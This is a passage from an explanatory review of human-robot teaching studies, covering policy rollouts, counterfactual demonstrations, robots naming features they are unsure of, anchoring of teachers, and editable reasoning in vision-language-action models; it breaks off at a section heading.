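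The software ran the policy from squares across the grid and counted a run as a success if it ended at a goal that the participant had used in a demonstration. It then animated five runs, with successes and failures in the same proportion as in the full set, except that it rounded the number of failures up. On a hypothetical grid with 40 starting squares, it would show three successes and two failures for a robot that succeeded from 28 squares, and four successes and one failure for a robot that succeeded from 38. Rounding up makes the second robot look worse than it is, but it shows the teacher that the robot still fails from some squares.

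The definition of success doesn't take preferences into account. Once a participant had used both goals, a robot that always went to the less preferred one would have counted as fully successful. The coffee robot's trip along path C would also count as a success under this definition, as it would in the systems that explain failures.

### What the teachers and the robot learned

The 26 participants were staff and students at Monash University. One group watched five runs after each set of demonstrations, while the other saw none until they had finished teaching. Both groups saw the percentage of squares from which the robot succeeded, and they could stop once it passed 95 per cent or after ten sets.

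After the first and last sets, participants predicted the robot's next move from five random squares. They also predicted whether it would end up at the preferred goal, the other goal or neither from five squares. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of five.

| Prediction | Without runs | With runs |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, after the first set | 1.90 | 3.30 |
| Goal, after the last set | 3.90 | 4.80 |
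| Next move, after the first set | 1.54 | 2.31 |
| Next move, after the last set | 3.31 | 4.00 |

All four differences between the groups were significant, although the researchers lost six people's goal predictions to a processing error. Guessing at random among the three outcomes would average 1.67, so people who had given five demonstrations but seen no runs could hardly predict where their own robot would go.

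The first test is better evidence of understanding than the last, because by the end the robots in the group with runs had learned more, and a robot that always reaches a goal is easier to predict than one that sometimes gets stuck. The preprint's abstract claimed better understanding, but the abstract of the published version, *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration* (2025), makes the more careful claim that people became better at predicting the robot's goals and actions.

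Every participant who saw runs eventually had a robot that succeeded from every square, and this group needed significantly fewer demonstrations. Without runs, six people used all ten sets, and four of them never reached 100 per cent. One participant in this group, who could see that the percentage had stopped changing but not where the robot needed help, said, "so I gave up".

Asking people what they find useful might not reveal this weakness. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), people generally rated every type of information about a robot's performance as useful for deciding whether to use the robot.

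People who watched the runs seem to have varied their demonstrations more. One realised that the robot was "not going to learn from one side", while some in the other group kept improving a single path. *Guide Me Through the Unexpected* (2025) showed in simulations that diverse, widespread demonstrations significantly affected how well a robot learned. Dallas and colleagues also found that robots that update only once, after the whole lesson, tend to receive less varied demonstrations. They attribute this largely to teachers not being able to see how the robot responds.

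These comments don't prove that better understanding caused the better teaching, because a teacher can respond to a failed run by demonstrating from the same square without knowing why the robot failed. The same is true of responding to the virtual learner's wrong guesses.

Participants hardly noticed the benefit that the tests detected. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the robot, how satisfied they were with it, or how demanding they found the task. In the PR2 gaze study, by contrast, people's ratings suggested a benefit that some of them had not received. Most participants in the current study rated their experience of robotics at 4 or more out of 7, so the study provides little evidence about complete beginners.

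### Choosing runs that reveal the gaps

*Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) reports two experiments with beginners. It compares teachers by the efficiency measure described earlier, which is the share of situations the robot handles correctly divided by the number of demonstrations.

In the first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics or machine learning guided a small robot arm through a flat maze with two obstacles. The robot had to learn to reach the target from anywhere in a starting area, which the researchers represented by 140 points. Each person taught it three times: once without help, once with a picture of the maze shown after each demonstration, and once with both the picture and rules for choosing the next starting point. The picture showed the robot's path from each point, in green if it would succeed and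 in red if it would fail. The rules included staying within four centimetres of a success and moving towards the largest group of failures.

Median efficiency was 7.6 per cent without help, 13.4 per cent with the picture (p = 0.006) and 14 per cent with the picture and rules (p = 0.017). Adding the rules to the picture made no significant difference (p = 0.801). Without help, people gave too few demonstrations, and only seven of the 30 taught the robot reasonably well. With the picture, everyone came close to full coverage. The researchers do not report varying the order of the three lessons, so practice may account for part of the gain.

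The second experiment used separate groups and a harder task. At a plant nursery, 36 workers without a robotics background taught a Sawyer arm to lift plants out of a tray and drop them in a bin. The tray had 100 positions, and each run took about 25 seconds, so showing them all would have taken more than 40 minutes. After each demonstration, the robot showed the first group nothing, tried the plant they had just demonstrated for the second group, and tried the four corners and the centre of the tray for the third. The fourth group chose which plants the robot should try and when.

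Each worker taught the robot from scratch in three sessions of up to 15 minutes. The table gives each group's average efficiency and the total number of mistakes its nine members made.

| Runs during teaching | Efficiency | Demonstrations for the wrong plant | Demonstrations that added little | Positions the robot had not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.78% | 4 | 54 | 499 |
| Plant just demonstrated | 13.89% | 0 | 51 | 619 |
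| Corners and centre | 23.54% | 3 | 6 | 827 |
| Plants the worker chose | 15.34% | 3 | 39 | 485 |

The last three columns correspond to three common mistakes by novices:

- Incorrect demonstrations don't show the intended task. Here, workers forgot which plant they had chosen and picked up another.
- Ambiguous demonstrations are too similar to earlier ones to teach the robot much. Sena and Howard attribute them to teachers who underestimate what the robot has already learned from each example.
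- Undemonstrated states are situations the robot still can't handle when the teacher stops. The researchers attribute these to teachers who overestimate the robot.

Showing the corners and centre almost eliminated repetitive demonstrations, and efficiency was significantly higher than in every other group (p < 0.001 for each comparison). Repeating the last plant helped people notice their own mistakes but did not show how far the skill extended. Merker and colleagues likewise found in 2026 that showing a run of the robot's policy was no better than giving no guidance. Workers who chose their own tests did little better than those who saw no runs, so beginners may need the software to choose informative runs.

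However, the most efficient group also left the most positions unlearned. If the counts cover all three sessions, each group had 2,700 positions to teach, and the robots failed at about 31 per cent of them after showing the corners and centre, compared with 18 per cent when they showed nothing. A teacher who gives a few good demonstrations and then stops can score well on efficiency while leaving many positions unlearned. The five runs took about two minutes after each demonstration, so a session had time for at most seven rounds. The researchers suggest that workers either ran out of time or stopped too soon. Teachers with more time might achieve both high efficiency and fewer failures, but the experiment did not test this.

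Efficiency was about 1.7 to 1.8 times as high with the picture or the five runs as without them, an improvement of roughly 70 to 80 per cent. The abstract lists gains of about 169 to 180 per cent, but those figures are the ratios of efficiency with these aids to efficiency without them.

Sena and Howard inferred people's beliefs about the robot from the demonstrations and did not test those beliefs separately. Their experiments are therefore stronger evidence that well-chosen runs improve teaching than that they do so by improving understanding.

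### Finding out what should not matter

A failed run shows where the robot needs help but may not show why. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs. When its new owner asks for a glass mug, it crashes into the coffee table. The owner might blame the table or the mug's position, but the robot failed because it had never seen a glass mug.

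To find the cause, the software first asks the owner for one demonstration of the correct behaviour. It then edits the scene, for example by changing the material of the mug or removing an object, and simulates what the policy would do in each version. It looks for

the smallest number of changes for which |robot's action − owner's action| < ε at every step

where ε is a small tolerance. If the robot would have acted as the owner did with a ceramic mug in the same place, the material is the likely cause. The owner sees the failed run beside the successful one, which is a counterfactual demonstration: it shows what the robot would have done if one thing had been different.

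The software then asks the owner whether the mug's material should matter. If the owner says no, it copies their demonstration into scenes with mugs of every material available to it and trains the policy on all of them. One demonstration and one answer can replace many demonstrations. In a test environment with 81 colours, for example, a single demonstration can provide an example in each colour if colour is irrelevant.

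The owner has to answer because the software can't distinguish a gap in the robot's experience from the owner's preference. One person may want any mug fetched the same way, while another considers the glass one a cup and doesn't want it when they ask for a mug. Similarly, if a robot was trained to fetch apples when told "get the fruit", its training doesn't establish whether an orange would do.

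Peng and colleagues tested the method with people in a simple navigation task, a maze with keys and doors, and a simulated object-handling task. Counterfactual demonstrations made people significantly more accurate at identifying what was irrelevant, and the robots needed fewer demonstrations to adapt. The link between understanding and feedback is unusually direct here, because once people understand what is irrelevant, they can give the robot the information it needs.

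The method works only for properties that the software can recognise and edit. If the coffee robot reacts to glare from the laptop screen, the software could show the robot's owner the same trip with the screen dark, but only if glare is on its list. Otherwise, it might find no explanation, or attribute the reaction to something else that changes the robot's behaviour in the same way. A mistaken answer could also do more damage than one bad demonstration, because the software would repeat the mistake in every copy.

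### Learning from a robot's wrong answers

The failures in these studies came from the robot's own policy, but a robot can also show a mistake on purpose so that a person can work out why it would not normally behave that way. Mathematics teachers use wrong solutions like this, and some studies have found that they help pupils remember a topic for longer. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), a thesis that appeared online in August 2026, tried the idea with robots. It extends an earlier method that teaches people a robot's policy through selected demonstrations and tests. According to AIhub's *Interview with Mike Lee* (2024), the earlier method cut the regret of people's predictions by 64 per cent compared with a baseline, but required people to make more mental effort.

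Participants learned the policies of two simulated robots on small grids. One was a taxi that delivered a package. It lost one point for every action, gained points at recharge stations and lost points in mud. Participants saw coloured shapes instead of mud and stations, so they had to infer the rewards from what the robot did.

Each demonstration rules out some weights, as the coffee robot's choices between paths did. If the taxi takes two extra steps to avoid a square of mud, the penalty for mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two steps. Someone who thinks it is smaller will expect the taxi to drive through. People in the earlier research often made this mistake, and Narayan used such common mistakes as the wrong examples.

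After the demonstrations, one group predicted the robot's path in new situations. A second group also explained their predictions. The third group saw a wrong path, explained the error, then gave the correct path and their reasons. All three groups saw the right answer if their own was wrong. Of the 39 online participants, 30 returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

None of the six hypotheses was supported. The kind of practice had no significant effect on the number of correct paths, either immediately (p = 0.528) or a day later (p = 0.873). It also had no significant effect on regret, perceived understanding or mental load. The groups that explained their answers or corrected mistakes improved slightly between the two tests, while the control group got worse, but these differences were not significant (p = 0.590 for correct paths and p = 0.234 for regret). The abstract suggests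 that the new exercises improve retention, but these results don't establish that. The groups had only 8 to 12 people at the second test, and Narayan estimates that a proper comparison would need 20 to 40 in each.

The participants' explanations are more informative about how people learn from a robot's behaviour. Of the 25 people who had to explain their answers, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards and trade-offs, such as judging that a detour to a green shape was not worth the extra distance. Two mostly copied earlier demonstrations, and four mostly restated the task. Those who reasoned about rewards generally predicted the robot best. This gives some support to models in which people do a kind of inverse reinforcement learning when they watch a robot.

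But the comparison groups were tiny, and asking for reasons may have encouraged people to look for trade-offs. People who were good at the task may also have found the trade-offs easier to describe. Participants only predicted what a robot with a fixed policy would do, so the study doesn't show whether reasoning about trade-offs would help them correct a robot.

### Training the teacher instead

Howard's group at King's College London has also tried to improve teaching without explaining what the robot has learned. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024), people practised on a skill for which the software had the ideal demonstration. They saw the position of a robot arm, drew an arrow to show the push it needed, and then saw the ideal arrow beside their own.

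In the experiment, 32 people used a simulated arm and another 32 used a real one. Everyone first taught the robot two skills, moving to a point and moving to a line. They then practised the first skill eight times, with or without the ideal arrows, and finally taught both skills again without the arrows. Error was the distance between the numbers defining the robot's learned policy and the correct ones.

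On the simulated arm, the trained group's error had fallen by 69.40 per cent at the end of practice. After the arrows were removed, it was 51.47 per cent below the starting level on the practised skill and 50.03 per cent below it on the unpractised one. On the real arm, error fell by 88.26 per cent during practice and by 77.34 per cent on the unpractised skill. The headline improvement of 78.83 per cent is the average of the two practice figures, measured while people still had the ideal arrows to guide them. The later results are better evidence that people had become better teachers, although the tests came immediately after training and the two skills were similar.

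The untrained groups also watched the robot perform what it had learned, but showed no comparable improvement. Many changed the direction of their arrows but never the length, another mistake that novices make. They apparently couldn't tell from watching the robot miss the target which part of the demonstration was wrong. These performances were a weaker form of explanation than the runs that Gu and colleagues selected, because the simulated arm always started from the same point.

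*Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) applied the same approach to scoring a robot's actions. The intended reward function penalised large movements to keep the robot's motion smooth, so a large movement that landed exactly on the target got the lowest score, −100, though a beginner might give it a high one. Ten people learned rules like this by comparing their scores with ideal ones, and another ten practised without the ideal scores.

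After training, errors in the scores for the practised skill fell by 83 per cent, and the robot's path came 89 per cent closer to the ideal (p = 0.013). On a new skill, errors in the scores fell by 64 per cent, which was also significant. The robot's path error fell by 70 per cent, but this was not significant (p = 0.27), although the abstract presents it as an effect of the training. Better feedback therefore did not clearly improve the robot's path on the new skill. Sun and colleagues suggest that several different policies earned the same total reward on that skill, which would make the robot's path a less sensitive measure of the teaching.

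Training has an advantage over explanation, because a person may need it only once and can then use it for tasks whose ideal solution nobody knows. It works well for teaching facts about the learning method that apply to every owner, such as the need to vary starting points or choose the right size of push. But the ideal scores in Sun and colleagues' exercise came from a reward function the researchers wrote, and no one can give the coffee robot's owner ideal scores for their own preferences. A trained owner who has seen only the first table would still not know that the robot undervalues the laptop.

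## Naming the part of the task the robot is unsure about

The coffee robot's software has a record of every demonstration, which may reveal features the owner neglected. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues use this record to find such a feature. The robot then names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. This is an explanation by features, but instead of giving weights, the robot tells the owner what it doesn't know.

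Suppose the owner carries the cup past the laptop at a distance of 20 centimetres, then 30, then 40. These demonstrations can't show whether the owner is indifferent to the laptop or merely neglected it, because each feature's weight is multiplied by its β in the probability of a demonstration:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁w₁f₁ + … + βₖwₖfₖ)

The laptop-distance feature drops out of the sum if either its weight or its β is zero. Standard inverse reinforcement learning uses a single β and infers from the varying distance that the laptop matters little, whereas Merker and colleagues have the robot ask about it.

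### Finding a neglected feature

People who attend to a feature tend to keep it fairly constant from one demonstration to the next, while a feature they neglect varies more. The software therefore starts by calculating each feature's variance:

variance = Σ (feature value − average)² / (number of demonstrations − 1)

For the three distances above, the average is 30 centimetres and the variance is (100 + 0 + 100) / 2, or 100 square centimetres.

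That number is hard to interpret by itself, because some features vary a lot even when people are careful. To find out what is normal, the researchers take each possible combination of features and simulate demonstrators who attend to those features and ignore the rest. They repeatedly draw ten of these simulated demonstrations and calculate each feature's variance. This gives two reference distributions for each feature, one for demonstrators who attend to it and one for those who don't.

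The software then evaluates every set of features the owner might have neglected. With four features, there are 16 such sets, including the empty one. For each set, it multiplies the likelihoods of the four observed variances. The table shows this step with invented numbers.

| Feature | Variance in the demonstrations | Likelihood if the owner attended to it | Likelihood if the owner neglected it |
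|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop distance | 100 cm² | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Distance from the person | 140 cm² | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Height above the table | 9 cm² | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Tilt of the cup | 16 square degrees | 0.40 | 0.02 |

If the owner neglected only the laptop, the combined likelihood is 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.009. If they neglected nothing, it is 0.0006, 15 times lower. If all 16 sets were equally probable beforehand, the laptop alone now has a probability of 64 per cent. The next most probable sets are the laptop and height, at 13 per cent, and the laptop and the person, at 11 per cent. The software picks the most probable set, so the robot names the laptop. Distance from the person varied more, but it often varies that much even when demonstrators are careful.

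A kitchen table also holds things that hardly matter, such as an apple or a fork. The cup's distance from them will vary too, and asking about each one would waste the owner's time. Before the detection step, the researchers therefore have the language model GPT-5.2 judge whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task, and instruct it to leave out a feature if in doubt. This filtering also keeps the calculation small, since eight features would give 256 possible sets.

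The filter can remove features that matter to owners with unusual wishes. If someone wants the cup kept away from a bowl for reasons the language model can't infer, the software drops the bowl from the list and the robot never asks about it. The detection step also treats the four variances as independent, although a path that swings away from the laptop may swing towards the person. The simulated demonstrators used to build the reference distributions either attend to a feature strongly or ignore it completely, while a real owner may pay attention to the laptop only occasionally.

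### Learning from two sets of demonstrations

The robot's explanation follows a template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." The owner then gives a few more demonstrations with the laptop in mind. The software now has two sets of demonstrations and assumes that the owner attended to different things in each:

| Demonstrations | β for laptop distance | β for the other three features |
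|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation | Low | High |
| After the explanation | High | Low |

The robot looks for the single set of weights that makes all the demonstrations most probable, using the first row of β values for the old demonstrations and the second row for the new ones. The researchers chose the high and low β values by testing them on simulated people.

The difference matters because an owner who concentrates on steering well clear of the laptop may let the cup tip a little. If the software treated all the demonstrations alike, it would lower its estimate of how much tipping matters. With separate values, it learns about the laptop from the new demonstrations and about the cup mainly from the old ones.

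The second set also helps to distinguish an owner who overlooked the laptop from one who doesn't care about it. If the distance to the laptop still varies after the robot has drawn attention to it, a low β can no longer explain the variation, so a low weight becomes the better explanation. But asking about the laptop may suggest to the owner that it ought to matter. Merker and colleagues propose that a later version could first ask whether the person cares about the feature at all, similar to how the robot in Peng and colleagues' study asked whether a mug's material should matter.

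The researchers tested the method on simulated people who gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five more about whatever the robot named. The robot generally learned a better reward function, and did so faster, than one that named features at random. It often did almost as well as a robot that knew from the start which features the person had neglected. Height above the table was a partial exception because paths that did well on the other three features often had a good height too, so neglecting it left little room for improvement.

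### Twelve people and a Franka arm

In the user study, 12 participants guided a real Franka arm, a research robot, as it carried a mug across a table. On average, they rated their experience with robots 4.2 out of 7. The researchers told them that the robot was bad at the task and that the mug should stay upright, low over the table, and away from electronics and people. The researchers repeated these goals before each condition.

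Every participant taught the robot under three conditions, in an order that varied between people:

- With no guidance, the robot simply asked them to show it how to move the mug to the edge of the table.
- With a rollout, the robot first carried the mug as its current reward function dictated, introducing this as how it thought it should do the task. It then asked for a demonstration.
- With a named feature, the robot said what it was uncertain about and asked for a demonstration focusing on that.

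After practicing, participants gave three demonstrations for a robot that had learned too little about distance from people and three for one that had learned too little about distance from the laptop. The software learned a new reward function from these and a fixed set of earlier demonstrations. To score it, the researchers used the correct weights to evaluate the paths it rated highest. On their scale, 1 is the difference between the best and the worst path in the test set.

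| | No guidance | Rollout | Named feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Average length of a demonstration | 17.3 s | 14.6 s | 16.6 s |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The learned reward function improved only when the robot named the feature it was unsure about, and this condition did significantly better than both of the others (p < 0.001). The gain was small, about 2 per cent of the scale. In the other two conditions, the new demonstrations made the reward function slightly worse. Workload did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.480), which is unsurprising because people pushed the same arm along much the same route each time.

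Participants as a group did not favour any condition either, so preference alone would have given a designer no reason to choose the explanation over the rollout. One participant who liked the explanation was glad to know exactly what the robot was unsure of, instead of having to do several things at once. People who liked the rollout said it gave them something concrete to repair. One participant who preferred no guidance said knowing what confused the robot made them think harder about how to convey the correction.

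After hearing an explanation, participants overwhelmingly reported that they had emphasised the feature it named, but after watching a rollout, they often emphasised a different one. The example of the two coffee tables suggests we should expect this, since a single path can be consistent with several different mistakes.

### Where the gain came from

The main comparison changed two things at once. In the named-feature condition, people heard an explanation, and the software gave the old and new demonstrations separate β values. In the other two conditions, the software treated all demonstrations alike because it had no information about what people had attended to.

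Merker and colleagues therefore reran the learning, treating all three conditions the same way. Without the separate values, the named-feature condition's average change fell from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as with no guidance. When all three conditions had the separate values, the gap between them narrowed and was no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183), although the named-feature condition still did slightly better. The study had only 12 people, so this doesn't show that the explanation had no effect on their demonstrations. But much of the benefit came from what the software could assume once the robot had told people which feature to focus on.

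The demonstrations help to explain this. People performed similarly on average in all three conditions on the feature that the robot had learned too little about. They had just heard all four goals, so even without guidance they tended to keep the mug away from the laptop. Their demonstrations already contained useful evidence about the laptop, and the software mainly needed an indication that this evidence was reliable.

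So a robot could apply the separate values without explaining anything to its owner. In this experiment, that would have produced much of the improvement. It would be riskier at home, where nobody reads the owner a list of goals before each lesson. An owner who neglected the laptop the first time may well neglect it again, and a robot that relied on the new demonstrations would then learn from an oversight. The explanation may therefore help more in a home than it did in the laboratory, but the study can't show this.

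The study also left two parts of the method untested. The earlier demonstrations were the same for everyone, and the researchers decided in advance which feature the robot would name, so the detection step never had to work on participants' own demonstrations. The researchers also told everyone to care about all four goals, so the study didn't test whether the robot could distinguish true indifference to a goal from neglect of it.

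In the follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, people choose between two paths. Merker and colleagues varied the robot's starting belief as well as the explanation, which came closer to separating the effect of what people hear from the effect of what the software assumes. The ordinary starting belief comes straight from the demonstrations, including anything they wrongly suggest about a neglected feature. The corrected belief keeps what the demonstrations show about well-taught features, treats every weight on a neglected feature as equally plausible, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. With the corrected belief, the robot's most informative questions are automatically about the neglected feature.

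The corrected belief and the explanation each improved the learned reward function, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). This is better evidence that the explanation itself helps, but it is not quite conclusive. Once the robot has given an explanation, the software interprets answers differently, assuming that the person looked only at the named feature. Part of the explanation's effect may again have come from that assumption.

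Unlike in the first study, the explanation also reduced people's workload (p = 0.002). Choosing between two paths on a screen takes little physical effort, so a hint about what to look for can do more to make the task easier. People who answered questions reported far less physical demand than those who had guided the Franka arm after an explanation (3.8 against 31.7), but overall workload did not differ significantly. These were separate groups of 12, so the comparison is rough.

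### The cost of directing attention

In the Franka study, people who heard an explanation became less consistent with one another on the features the robot had not named. The table shows the spread between people's averages with an explanation as a multiple of the spread with no guidance.

| Feature | When the robot named distance from people | When the robot named distance from the laptop |
|---|---|---|
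| Distance from people | 4.5 (named) | 2.0 |
| Distance from the laptop | 3.4 | 2.2 (named) |
| Height above the table | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Uprightness of the mug | 1.9 | 2.1 |

To some extent, the researchers had asked participants to pay less attention to the other features, by telling them to focus only on what the robot didn't understand. This does no harm if earlier demonstrations cover those features well and the software relies on those demonstrations. But if the software pools all the demonstrations, it will wrongly infer that participants changed their minds about the mug. That probably contributed to the poor result in the named-feature condition when the software treated all demonstrations alike.

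Another cause of the spread on the named features is that people understood the sentence about the laptop in two ways, as Merker and colleagues found. Some thought they should show a safe working distance, and came closer than they had without guidance. Others thought they should show how to stay as far away as possible. Both readings are reasonable, but they teach the robot different things. The researchers suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour. A fuller sentence might also help, such as "I don't know how far from the laptop you want me to stay."

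An explanation that narrows attention also makes it harder for the robot to learn how a person weighs one feature against another. In the earlier example, an owner who preferred path D to path C on the second table raised the robot's belief in the correct weights from 50 to 70 per cent. That calculation assumed the owner had weighed the laptop against the risk of a spill. If the robot had told them to think only about the laptop, the same choice would raise its belief to 56 per cent, because someone who looks only at the laptop will probably choose D even if they care much more about spills.

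More answers of the same kind may not solve the problem. In the simulations for *Asking Smarter Questions*, progress stalled or reversed because the weight on a single named feature kept growing. The method limits the overall size of the weights, so the other weights had to shrink. The obvious remedy is to widen the person's attention again once the robot has learned the basics about the named feature. The robot could say, "Now I know that you want me to keep away from the laptop. Would you accept a slightly greater risk of a spill to do that?" The paper leaves open when a robot should do this and whether changing the instructions would confuse people.

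### When the robot names the wrong feature

In both studies with people, the robot always named the right feature. A robot at home would sometimes name the wrong one, and the learning method would then compound the error. Suppose the coffee robot names height above the table when the owner had neglected the laptop. The owner spends three demonstrations on height, which they had already taught well, and the software now gives little weight to the earlier evidence about height. It still assumes that the owner was attending to the laptop in the old demonstrations, so it treats the varying distances from the laptop as a sign that the owner doesn't care about them. If the owner is careful around the laptop in the new demonstrations, the software largely ignores this, because β for that feature is now low.

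Merker and colleagues found in simulations that when the software wrongly flagged a feature that the demonstrations had covered well, the robot started from a worse reward function and needed answers from the person to relearn what it had discarded. The simulated people did exactly what the robot asked. A real owner might notice that height was never the problem and demonstrate what they thought the robot needed, or they might trust the robot and stop thinking about the laptop. Neither study tested which is more likely.

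### Whether explanations anchor the teacher

A teacher who sees the robot's view of a task may shift towards it, even when the robot is wrong. Psychologists call this anchoring. It would undermine the purpose of an explanation, because the teacher's feedback would repeat the robot's mistakes.

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, found signs of it in a task without a robot. They had 36 people teach a program to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. The program picked the cases it was least sure about. One group gave their own answers. A second saw the program's prediction and said whether it was right. A third also saw a bar chart of the features behind the prediction, such as occupation and marital status. Everyone taught two programs, one that had barely begun to learn and one that had nearly finished, using 20 cases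 for each.

Compared with seeing the prediction alone, seeing charts showing the reasons for it helped people who had done well in a practice round to give more correct answers, but led those who had done badly to give fewer (p = 0.03 for the difference between them). The less knowledgeable people also agreed more often with wrong predictions (p = 0.05). The researchers had expected the charts to help people who knew least about incomes. With 12 people in each group, these results are tentative. The charts had no significant effect on how accurate the program became.

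The charts had benefits too. People who saw them trusted the beginner program less than the nearly finished one (2.42 against 2.99 out of 5), whereas people who saw only predictions trusted the beginner more (3.83 against 2.71). People who saw the charts also commented on a wider range of features, while those who saw only predictions mostly commented on the person's job. With the charts, 81 comments were about how much a feature should count, such as "Too much weight put into being married". But the program learned only from the yes-or-no answers, so these comments could not improve it. In the scouting game, too, people's understanding may have been less useful because of the kind of answer they could give.

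For the coffee robot, knowing the task means knowing what the owner wants, and nobody knows that better than the owner. This should offer some protection against anchoring. But an owner who has never thought about how much the laptop matters is in a similar position to the people who knew little about incomes, and might accept the robot's view because they have none of their own.

Newer and larger experiments are somewhat reassuring about one form of anchoring, in which a good or bad first impression affects later feedback. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, had 713 people check the explanations of a fictitious image classifier. Each explanation was a box around the part of a blurred photograph where the classifier had supposedly found a face. People had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

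In the first experiment, the share of correct boxes rose from 40 to 80 per cent for one group, fell from 80 to 40 per cent for another, and stayed at 60 per cent for a third. People's corrections were 75 or 76 per cent accurate in every group. On difficult photographs, people who saw most of the errors early agreed slightly less with wrong boxes (19 per cent overlap, against 24 per cent in the other two groups). In the second experiment, people believed that the classifier had been updated between two sessions, and its earlier performance did not significantly affect how much they agreed with it afterwards.

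These experiments varied the order of the explanations, but everyone saw a box on every photograph, so the results can't show whether the boxes biased people towards the wrong answer. In the first experiment, people's final boxes covered 80 per cent of the face when the classifier's box was correct and 69 per cent when it was wrong. Anchoring could explain some of that gap, but confirming a perfect box is also easier than placing one by hand.

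People may be more likely to follow advice from a physical robot than from a screen. In *Let people fail!* (Matarese, Rea and colleagues, 2024), people learned to run a simulated nuclear power plant with advice from a computer, with advice from the humanoid robot iCub, or without help. The advisers could give reasons adapted to what the person seemed about to do. When people had asked for such reasons, they dropped their own choice and followed the robot 65 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the computer (p = 0.038). The advice was good, so following it was reasonable at the time, but people who had worked without help did better on a final test than three of the four groups with an adviser.

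The comparison is limited because the groups were small and the computer and robot sessions took place in different countries. The participants were also learning from the robot, not teaching it. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) reports that people withheld necessary physical corrections more often from a less competent robot. People's beliefs about a robot can therefore affect whether they correct it, even when it gives no explanation.

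A sentence that names a feature seems less likely to anchor people than the charts and boxes did, because it doesn't suggest an answer. The owner hears that the robot is unsure about the laptop, but not how close it plans to go. Any anchoring would affect which features the owner thinks about. A rollout, however, does suggest an answer, and one participant in the Franka study who preferred it described making the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". Teaching this way is easy, but the demonstration may stay too close to the robot's mistake.

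The demonstrations in that study are weak evidence of such an effect. Merker and colleagues report scores for distance from people and distance from the laptop, where a lower score means that people came closer. Average scores were slightly lower after a rollout (0.393 and 0.360) than with no guidance (0.412 and 0.378) or a named feature (0.418 and 0.380), but the differences are small and could easily be due to chance. A direct test would have the robot show rollouts that pass the laptop at different distances and measure whether people's demonstrations shift with them.

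## Robots that state their reasoning in words and accept corrections

The robots that named a feature or compared two paths drew on a short list of features. Many newer robots have no such list. They run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the tray", and outputs a short series of arm movements. If a coffee robot of this kind passes too close to the laptop, its owner can't look up the weight it gives to distance from the laptop, because the network doesn't store one.

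Some of these models write a few words or sentences before they move. In REFLECT, a separate language model explained a failure after the event. Here, the same network writes the text first and then uses it as part of the input for the movement. Leaving out the instruction for simplicity, the probability of a text and a movement together is

P(text, movement | image) = P(text | image) × P(movement | text, image)

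An owner who rewrites the text overrides the first factor. Whether the arm then moves differently depends on the second factor, which still contains the image. If the network has learned to rely almost entirely on the image, the text will be a poor guide to how the arm will move, and editing it will have little effect.

### Text that a person can replace

*RT-H* (2024) describes an early model of this kind, which is queried twice. The first query requests the robot's next skill for its task, and the model responds with a short phrase describing a movement, such as "move arm forward". The second query includes that phrase and requests the action itself. Between the two, a person can change the phrase to "move arm left". The model then works out the motor commands, so the person doesn't have to push the arm. But the phrase gives no reason for the movement. An owner who reads "move arm forward"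 as the cup nears the laptop learns what the robot is about to do, but not whether it has taken the laptop into account.

Later models write out more of their reasoning. Zawalski and colleagues trained one, called Embodied Chain-of-Thought, to reason step by step before acting. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's success on the hardest tasks rose from 32 to 80 per cent when Zawalski's team used human feedback to rewrite its text once per attempt. Correcting the text can therefore improve a robot's behaviour, but it is unclear how much reading the original text helped people give that feedback, since someone who only watched the robot fail might have given the same advice.

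In *Guide, Think, Act*, Ling, Lian and colleagues (2026) let people correct a robot's reasoning by marking its camera image. The model splits the task into steps, marks the target object and the spot to touch, then sketches a path for the robot's hand across the image. A person can add a point, a box or a rough line, either at the start or partway through, and the model regenerates its reasoning using this hint. The owner of the coffee robot could draw a line round the laptop, which is more precise than saying "not so close".

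The model completed 81.2 per cent of the tasks in a familiar simulated test, but that figure measures general skill, not the effect of correction. Ling and colleagues also report that a single hint substantially raised success when the scene was unfamiliar or ambiguous. In their large-scale tests of ambiguous scenes, however, the hints came from the simulator, which had the right answer. Those tests therefore show the effect of accurate hints, which people may not always give.

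A robot can also write a sentence for a person to check before it acts. Hori, Masuyama and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Confirmation Generation and Action Planning Using Long-context Q-Former*, trained models on cooking videos to produce both this sentence and a list of steps for a one-armed robot. One of their examples shows the risk that the sentence and the steps won't match. For a video of someone chopping cabbage, an older model, used for comparison, produced steps for cutting a potato and the sentence "grate some parmesan cheese on top of the salad". A person who corrected that sentence would still not know that the steps were for a potato. The improved model got the cabbage right in both the sentence and the steps.

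### Changing the text and watching the arm

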